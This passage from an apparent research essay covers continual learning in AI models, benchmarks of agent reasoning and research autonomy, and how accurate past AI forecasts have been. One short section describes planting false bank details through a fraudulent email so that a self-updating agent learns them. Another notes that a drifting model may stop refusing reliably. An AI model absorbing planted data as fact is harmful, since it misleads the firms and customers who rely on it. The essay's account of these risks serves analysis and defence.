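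It seems that within Amodei's estimate of a year or two, a large company could release a product that consolidates isolated facts and well-demonstrated skills into a model's weights. Patel's estimate of 5 to 10 years is easier to defend for a model that builds up judgement over months of unscored work, because no experiment has yet produced a trend to extrapolate.

### Serving and testing a model that keeps changing

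A working method could still take time to reach users. In Hope, almost all the weights can change in each session, whereas Titans changes only a separate memory module. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that this makes Hope much harder to serve efficiently to many people at once. The essay predicts that the first uses will be updates that a company computes once and shares with everybody, such as recent news. Private copies for large firms, trained on their code, documents and internal messages, might come next. A senior engineer can cost more than $200,000 a year, so an expensive copy could be worth paying for.

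Shared updates are cheaper, but if a provider trained one model on all its customers' sessions, the name Heron, or something more sensitive, might turn up in the model's answers to a competitor. Deleting the name from the weights is also harder than deleting it from a notes file. To be sure it was gone, the provider might have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat every later update without the name.

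A model that learns from use can also learn things that somebody planted. Suppose a fraudster emails a firm to say that a supplier's bank details have changed, and an agent reads the email. If the agent saves the false account number in a notes file, a colleague might spot it. If the email is distilled into the model's weights overnight, the agent might later give the wrong number with no record of its source. Developers would need a way to decide which experiences are fit to learn from, and attackers would try to get past it.

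Testing may cause the longest delay. Developers now test a model before release and can assume that it won't change afterward. The overhang essay argues that if a model's concepts shift as it learns, it may start to interpret a request differently and stop refusing it reliably. According to the essay, more of the safety work is likely to move from testing before release to monitoring during use and limiting what the model may change.

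Gradual damage is also hard to detect. Suppose a developer checks each night's version with 1,000 questions, and the model normally gets 80 percent right. The standard error of the score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points

A half-point loss would be too small to distinguish from noise. Comparing the two versions question by question would help, but the developer would still need a large number of questions to be confident about such a small change. After a month of such losses, the damage would be obvious, but the developer would have to work out which of 30 updates had caused it. A provider with a separate model for each of 1,000 customers would have to run those checks 1,000 times a night.

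## How far models now reason without human direction

In an October 2025 interview, Karpathy doubted models' memory and their ability to solve unfamiliar problems, check their own work and complete long jobs without supervision. A model can improve at the other three while its weights stay fixed, so reasoning could become good enough well before memory does. In the year after the interview, models improved greatly on problems with a definite answer, but much less at judging work that has no definite answer.

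### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. One resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to work out the rules by trying things, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Because the games are new, remembering how people usually solve such problems helps little, so the games are a fair test of the weakness Karpathy noticed on nanochat. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

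*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) described its benchmark, on release in March 2026, as the only general test of agents that models had not yet mastered. The best score at the time was 0.50 percent, as later corrected. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with one harness and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and it carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context. It preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses the conversation when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six settings for how much it reasons before acting:

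| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra with maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Preserved reasoning can hardly explain this gap, since the run with no reasoning effort had little or none to preserve. The fuller record of earlier moves probably explains most of it. This fits the Continual Learning Bench results, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned less with a notepad than with its whole history.

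OpenAI had noticed the problem before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no model on the leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its context was compressed. So some of the low scores in the first half of 2026 reflected poor context management rather than poor reasoning. But the models also improved a great deal, because GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 percent on the Standard harness.

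ARC Prize also counts actions to measure how much experience a player needs. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many per level on average. Patel had suggested judging how well a system learns by how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. By that measure, Astra learns within a session at least as fast as an ordinary person. But Astra was far more expensive, at about $17,000 for that run, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

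ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, whereas a customer or competitor might change their behaviour halfway through. *ARC-AGI-3* also warns that earlier versions of the benchmark became easier to overfit once training data targeted them. The games are grindable in Patel's sense, and models may not solve unfamiliar problems as quickly when those problems are not grindable.

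### Problems that nobody had solved

Models are less likely to have memorised answers to problems that are still unsolved. For Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős. A model has to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet.

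Epoch tried five models, and only a pre-release version of Astra solved anything. It solved 2 of the 68 problems, after about 15 hours on one and 16 on the other. Epoch then made many more attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets, and brought the total to five:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
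| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Most of the other problems also got between two and five attempts, 172 in all, and every one failed. Epoch spent about $10,000 per solved problem in the benchmark run and about $44,000 when all attempts are included.

The score of 2 in 68 understates what models can do, because they had to write each proof in Lean as well as find it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its ordinary proof took 18 pages, while a later Lean version was 1.2 million lines long. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by someone, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Quanta Magazine quotes Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, as saying that such models are dramatically changing how people do mathematical research.

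These results strongly suggest that models do more than repeat what they have seen. They don't show that a model can choose its own direction, because Erdős posed the problems, Bloom picked them, and Epoch gave the models an exact statement to prove.

### Checking work without an answer key

Lean makes an unreliable model useful. Take a model whose attempts are right 5 percent of the time, and a judge that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones (the figures are invented). The share of accepted answers that are right is:

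(0.05 × 0.90) ÷ (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.20) ≈ 0.19

Four out of five accepted answers would be wrong. If the judge never accepted a wrong answer, a developer could run hundreds of attempts and discard the ones it rejected. Lean comes very close to never accepting a wrong answer. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

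Models can also check their own work well when they get quick feedback. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), the best systems in a 2025 competition on an earlier ARC benchmark proposed an answer, tested it against feedback and repeated the process. When Astra could run its own code in the ARC-AGI-3 maze game, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened next.

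Research papers have no such feedback. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do without it, using the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble the data it started with. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate GPU budget to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The original authors then graded the result.

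The agent could send its draft to a reviewer, a second agent that saw only the finished paper. The reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later raised, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them among many minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI review tools.

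The agents were much better at catching factual errors. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught it every time. When a new experiment appeared to reverse one agent's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. So Karpathy's complaint about self-checking no longer holds for such errors, although Kirgis and colleagues found in other work that leading models are still poor at telling whether they have completed a task.

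Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could drive quick progress, because developers could use its verdicts as a reward in training. That would be one way around Karpathy's problem of grading partial work. Their experiment can't show that such a reviewer exists, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. A usable reviewer would also have to be harder to fool than the judge Karpathy described.

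### A week on the benchmark, an afternoon at work

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes, roughly of this form:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^k)

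An agent succeeds half the time on tasks exactly as long as the horizon, and k sets how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

In May 2026, METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The formula shows how quickly the estimate becomes unstable when a model can do nearly everything in the set. In a made-up case, a model completes 95 percent of one-hour tasks, and the longest tasks available are 20 that take eight hours each:

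| Eight-hour tasks completed | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 28 hours |
| 16 of 20 | 51 hours |
| 17 of 20 | 158 hours |

One extra success can triple the estimate, because the point where the curve reaches one half lies far beyond anything the model has tried.

On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026) updated the measure for METR on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

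METR's older tasks came with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its time horizons with what a new hire could do, because the people it timed were also new to the project. It also found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

OpenAI's records of its own research give a lower figure. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI's next goal, an automated researcher by March 2028, as a system that could set its own questions.

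In November, a second edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents finished research tasks on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to these four numbers, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a horizon of about 54 minutes in March and 2 hours 20 minutes in October. The horizon doubled every five months, which is fast, but the October figure is about one-seventeenth of a 40-hour week. The comparison is rough because OpenAI only estimates how long its tasks would take a person. Its researchers may also have given agents harder work as the models improved.

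In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the same company's data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. He finds that the length of tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than the popular charts predict. The fitted curve also shows slow growth, from about 13 minutes in March to 17 in October, though those lengths are well outside the range of the four numbers. If that is right, agents became much more likely to complete a long task but hardly more reliable on short ones. This resembles the slow gains in reliability of Karpathy's march of nines.

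Success also depends on the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers who have to check everything an agent does haven't fully handed over the task. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people must spend considerable time correcting.

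### What six days alone produced

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the results came in, 9 of 11 collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The papers were still poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but the agents gave up on those ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that might reveal a change in the data. When none worked, it concluded that no such signal existed, which its human reviewer called "a huge leap".

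The agents didn't start again when their drafts kept getting rejected, although they had time left, more than half of their model budget unspent, and the ability to launch a fresh helper with none of the old assumptions. Instead, one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline. Both forgot instructions as the days passed and exceeded the page limit. A second harness didn't fix the problem. When the researchers repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex, the agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left for testing the one it chose.

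Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. The models they tested were older than Astra, which does so much better on unfamiliar games that repeating the experiment might give a different result. But the reviewers gave low marks mainly for poor choices of data and experiments, which more computing power would not have corrected.

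### Faster than a decade, but for which kind of reasoning?

People who think the gap is closing far faster than Karpathy expected can point to a rise in scores on unfamiliar games from 0.50 to 62.7 percent in six months, and to a doubling of unaided success on OpenAI's shorter research tasks in seven months. They can also argue that models will acquire judgement next. OpenAI's staff still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the company's November figures. But one researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than agents at recognising which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure this would last.

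The other reading is that scores rise on tasks whose answers a computer can check, because reinforcement learning works best on them. METR's November update supports this reading. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. Anthropic staff also told METR that research there advances mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions, though Infobae notes signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

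The first reading is more convincing when someone other than the model sets the goal and a program can check the result. Much of what Karpathy expected to take a decade arrived within a year on such tasks, although reliability lags behind. The second reading fits better for choosing a goal or deciding when to abandon an approach, but it rests on a handful of experiments with no earlier results for comparison. Those experiments are consistent with either slow progress or a sudden jump next year.

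Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the models' judgement is improving along with their other abilities, some of those papers should start to be accepted. Otherwise, the newer agents will probably run better experiments and write more clearly but still have their papers rejected for the same reasons.

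## How forecasts of test scores and milestones compare with results

Forecasts of when models will learn on the job can't be checked yet, because none with a clear threshold has reached its deadline. Forecasts of test scores are the nearest substitute. Researchers have collected thousands of them since 2021, each with a number and a date, and many of the dates have passed.

### Grading a probability

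A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. About 70 percent of the events she considers 70 percent likely should occur. If she predicts a number, such as a test score, she gives a range, and nine out of ten results should fall inside her 90 percent ranges.

The Brier score grades individual probabilities:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a benchmark of questions about world events. Its *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports an average score of 0.081 for superforecasters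 and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best language model at the time.

In October 2025, a small prediction market put the chance of a continual-learning breakthrough before 2027 at about 40 percent. That forecast will have a Brier score of 0.16 if nothing qualifies by then and 0.36 if something does. Either way, one result would be weak evidence of the traders' skill.

### Four tests and a deadline

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores AI would reach on four tests at the end of June in each of the next four years. MATH, which his own group had built, consists of competition problems. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two tested recognition of actions in videos and of images altered to fool the model. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per test. Steinhardt (2022),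 in *AI forecasting one year in*, gives the first results:

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Videos (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Altered images (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The forecasters did not expect MATH scores to pass 50 percent until 2025, and Steinhardt thought even that was optimistic. Both the MATH and the MMLU results were far into the tails of the predicted ranges.

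The size of the MATH error is partly due to luck. Google's Minerva model scored the 50.3 percent, and its result came out on the day the forecasts resolved. If it had come out a day later, the best score would still have been about 7 percent, and the forecast of 12.7 percent would have looked slightly too optimistic, though the forecasters would have been just as wrong about where the field was heading.

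Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter, but that can't be the whole explanation. Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, made a separate forecast for Steinhardt without this limit and gave only about a one-in-four chance that MATH scores would be above 50.3 percent in 2026. Models reached that score four years early.

Forecasts for the next year were better. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022, after the surprise. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6 percent. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) places that score at the 41st percentile of his range, meaning that he had given a 41 percent chance to a lower score. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. Forecasters on the site Metaculus did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly again on MMLU. Their median was 72.5 percent, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining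 two existing methods would already give 74.2 percent.

Two good forecasts are only a short track record, and scores also depend on the test rules. The contest barred calculators, but within weeks of the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run its own code scored 84.3 percent, nearly 15 points higher. The choice of harness later made a similar difference on ARC-AGI-3.

### A gold medal by 2025

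The largest set of scored forecasts from that period comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields predicted risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Four of the questions that had resolved by mid-2025 concerned AI test results. One was whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading math contest for high-school students, which AI systems did in July 2025.

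The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the results that occurred. The Brier scores below treat each result as a yes-or-no event:

| Result | Experts | Brier score | Superforecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 0.62 | 9.3% | 0.82 |
| MMLU | 25% | 0.56 | 7.2% | 0.86 |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 0.32 | 20.1% | 0.64 |
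| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.3% | 0.95 |

For the olympiad, the calculation is:

(0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

(0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Both scores are close to the worst possible, but a single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. The tournament had 38 resolved questions, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave 2.3 percent to each of 38 unrelated events would have a 59 percent chance of seeing at least one happen. The gold medal is modest evidence in favour of the experts, who considered it 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did.

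Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance than one. But rapid improvement in language models raised all four scores, so it is more accurate to count the misses as one large surprise than as four separate ones. The superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000, but that would be the combined probability only if the results were independent.

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Experts had also expected faster progress in green technology, and there the superforecasters were closer. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So some of the experts' advantage on AI may have come from the optimism that people often have about their own field.

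In both groups, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

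The AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The table below uses data from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Its last column shows the actual rise divided by the rise the median forecaster expected, so a value above 1 means the forecast was too low.

| Measure | Before | Forecast | Result | Actual rise ÷ expected rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
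| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.27 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

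These forecasts were much more accurate than those of 2021 and 2022, at least for test scores. The deadline was only a year away, and the respondents were mostly people who follow AI closely. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Respondents came from X and a newsletter, so the results can't be taken as typical of AI researchers.

Even this group expected only about half the actual revenue. The out-of-date starting figure doesn't account for the error. Companies' actual revenue at the end of 2024 was around $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

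Respondents did about as well as a coin on three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangerous capabilities. They gave probabilities of 60, 30 and 65 percent, and OpenAI raised all three:

(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.26

People who expected human-level machines before 2030 predicted test scores no more accurately than people who expected them later. In the persuasion tournament, accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with beliefs about risks by 2100. So accuracy on test scores doesn't show whose date for memory consolidation to trust. Someone can predict every score correctly and still think that an AI able to learn a job is decades away. Epoch AI explains that Erdil and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what the scores imply.

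Experts not especially inclined to predict fast timelines were still underestimating progress at the end of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent after the survey closed, about five years earlier than forecast.

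The miss looks smaller in terms of problems solved. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems, so 14 percent is about two of them and 33 percent is five. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore added two to the total. With so few problems, the standard error of its score is about 12 percentage points. LiveCodeBench Pro also changes its problems over time, and models may score lower on later sets. Lower scores wouldn't make the 2026 forecast correct, because the question counts the best result and so has to resolve at 33 percent or higher.

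Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) grades forecasts its author made in mid-January. By early March, her forecast for the 50 percent time horizon on software tasks already looked clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. In the summer she decided that this prediction had been wrong too, but when she tried to grade it, she found it more ambiguous than she had assumed. Predictions in ordinary words are often hard to grade for this reason, and one about "learning on the job" would be too.

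The Forecasting Research Institute's panel had also estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put it at 81 percent and another quarter at 30 percent. OpenAI announced such a solution in autumn 2026. If it stands, a forecast of 81 percent has a Brier score of 0.04 and one of 30 percent has a score of 0.49. The experts disagreed widely even about a well-defined event in a field where AI was improving quickly.

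### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some people expected milestones too soon. One forecaster in *2025 in AI predictions* gave a 60 percent chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, which earned a Brier score of 0.36. His score would have been the same if he had been wrong by decades rather than by about a year. The same list includes Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and grades it mostly false.

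*AI 2027* is a more useful case because it made many specific predictions, which its authors later checked. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's numerical measures in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

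The overall figure depends on how the graders combine their results. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75 percent of the predicted pace and a median of 84 percent, because 7 of the 15 predictions are about computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category, since it thinks computing power is easier to predict than what models will do with it. This choice is reasonable, and it gives a lower figure. The 80 percent time horizon has two grades, 1.04 times the pace in the forecasters' model and 0.66 times the pace in their published graph, which contained an error.

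In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised the estimate of progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace, or about 75 percent. Some of this increase may come from a change in the questions, because the new grading left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one on SWE-bench. An AI that could replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60 percent.

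One of the weakest grades was for how much AI speeds up AI research. One of the graders, replying to a reader at Second Thoughts, explained that a figure of 17 percent for this measure was so low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose forecasters think AI speeds up research 1.2 times and expect this to reach 1.5. They later decide that the true figure was 1.05 at the start and is 1.25 now. The real rise is 0.20, two-thirds of the 0.30 they expected. But measured from their original starting point, it is only 0.05:

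0.05 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 17 percent

In the scenario, AI makes this research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, which suggests this prediction may turn out close to right. However, METR measured overall progress, and only at one company.

Calling *AI 2027* a failed forecast is somewhat unfair, even at 65 percent. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026) that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, and that adding detail makes any scenario less likely. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about three years later than in the scenario.

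Some of the scenario's worst misses concern people and governments. By August 2026, the Chinese government had not visibly merged the country's AI projects, as the scenario had expected it to, and public concern about AI had risen much less than predicted. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This makes sense for planning but makes the forecasts harder to score, because a new law or a voluntary slowdown would mean the condition had not been met.

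Some of Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts erred in the other direction. In 2021 he wrote a scenario for the five years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises it highly but lists some errors. He predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda that didn't happen. The post's author co-wrote *AI 2027*, and other readers might grade the scenario less generously. Still, the two late dates suggest that Kokotajlo doesn't always predict events too early.

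### Why a moving date is not a score

The best-known estimates of when AI will match people come from surveys by the research group AI Impacts. They ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts defines as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) lists the median date from each survey:

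| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026). By February 2026, it was 2033, according to *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*.

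The tables show only that a later group of people gave an earlier date. People often cite these changes as evidence that experts were wrong and forecasters who expected fast progress were right, but the forecasts can't be scored yet because the event hasn't happened. If it happens in 2060, the 2022 survey will have been almost exactly right and the later ones too early.

Repeated changes to forecasts in the same direction suggest that forecasters have been slow to adjust to evidence. A forecaster who uses evidence well should not be able to predict which way she will change her mind, because if she expected to raise her probability next year, she should raise it now. But the AI Impacts surveys contain only three changes, and most of the movement came in the 14 months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a single surprise could explain most of it.

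Rewording the question can also shift the forecast date further than eight years of progress did. In the December 2024 survey, the median date by which machines could do every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the median for every task. The two descriptions sound nearly equivalent, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers differ so much.

Each respondent gives only a few combinations of year and probability, and analysts have to turn everyone's answers into a single date. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that the analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and then combines the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Suppose that three people give a 90, 20 and 10 percent chance of an event by 2040. Their average is 40 percent but their median is 20 percent, so a summary based on averages would put the event earlier than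 one based on medians.

Survey forecasts also depend on who answers and when. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and analysed answers from 1,580. People at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of a bias in the other direction, since people who are optimistic about a field are more likely to join it. The latest results appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the survey, so the 2042 date reflects opinions from before Karpathy's interview and all progress since the survey.

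Dates from formal models can move just as much if one input is wrong. A comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective on a well-known model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who also came third of the 421 respondents in the 2025 survey. Her model was fairly accurate about spending and the price of computing, but it assumed that better algorithms would make training 30 percent more efficient each year. The retrospective puts the true figure at 200 percent. Over five years, the difference is:

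3⁵ ÷ 1.3⁵ ≈ 65

Cotra had based the lower rate mainly on research into an old image-recognition task, on which most of the easy improvements had already been made. She had said this was the input she was least certain about.

### Hard enough, but not too hard

Forecasters have usually underestimated test scores. Superforecasters were further off than AI experts, while people who follow AI closely were nearly right by 2025. Respondents to the 2025 survey underestimated revenue more than any test score. Forecasters have tended to overestimate the response of governments and the public, and in Steinhardt's contest they also overestimated a model's ability to withstand images designed to fool it. That result comes from only one test, but this kind of reliability matters more for unsupervised work than a high score on familiar questions.

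Forecasts of test scores tend to be too low partly because of how people choose the tests. A benchmark is most useful when models do badly on it now but might do well soon. It can't measure progress if models already get everything right, and few people bother to build one for a task that looks hopeless. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. Scores on other tests have also risen quickly after release. A reader of *AI forecasting one year in* cited LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3 to 49 percent within a year. Companies also train their models to do well on a test once it is well known.

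No such test exists for learning a job over six months, so the forecasting record doesn't cover it. Forecasters who underestimated MATH scores haven't necessarily underestimated progress on memory. But the selection of hard but reachable tests can't explain all of the underestimates, because revenue wasn't chosen that way and the 2025 forecasts for it were still far too low. Customers spent much more than even enthusiasts had expected on models that still couldn't remember the previous day's work.

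Extending the current trend has been at least as accurate as most people's judgement, but forecasters of memory consolidation still have hardly any trend to extend. Until someone runs newer models on Continual Learning Bench, they can't tell whether gains from memory double every year or barely change.

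## How long earlier gaps took to close, and what that says about ten years

A forecaster with no trend to extend can look at how long similar problems stayed unsolved after someone described them. The answer depends heavily on which problems she picks, what date she measures from and what she counts as a solution.

### Nine years for a pronoun test

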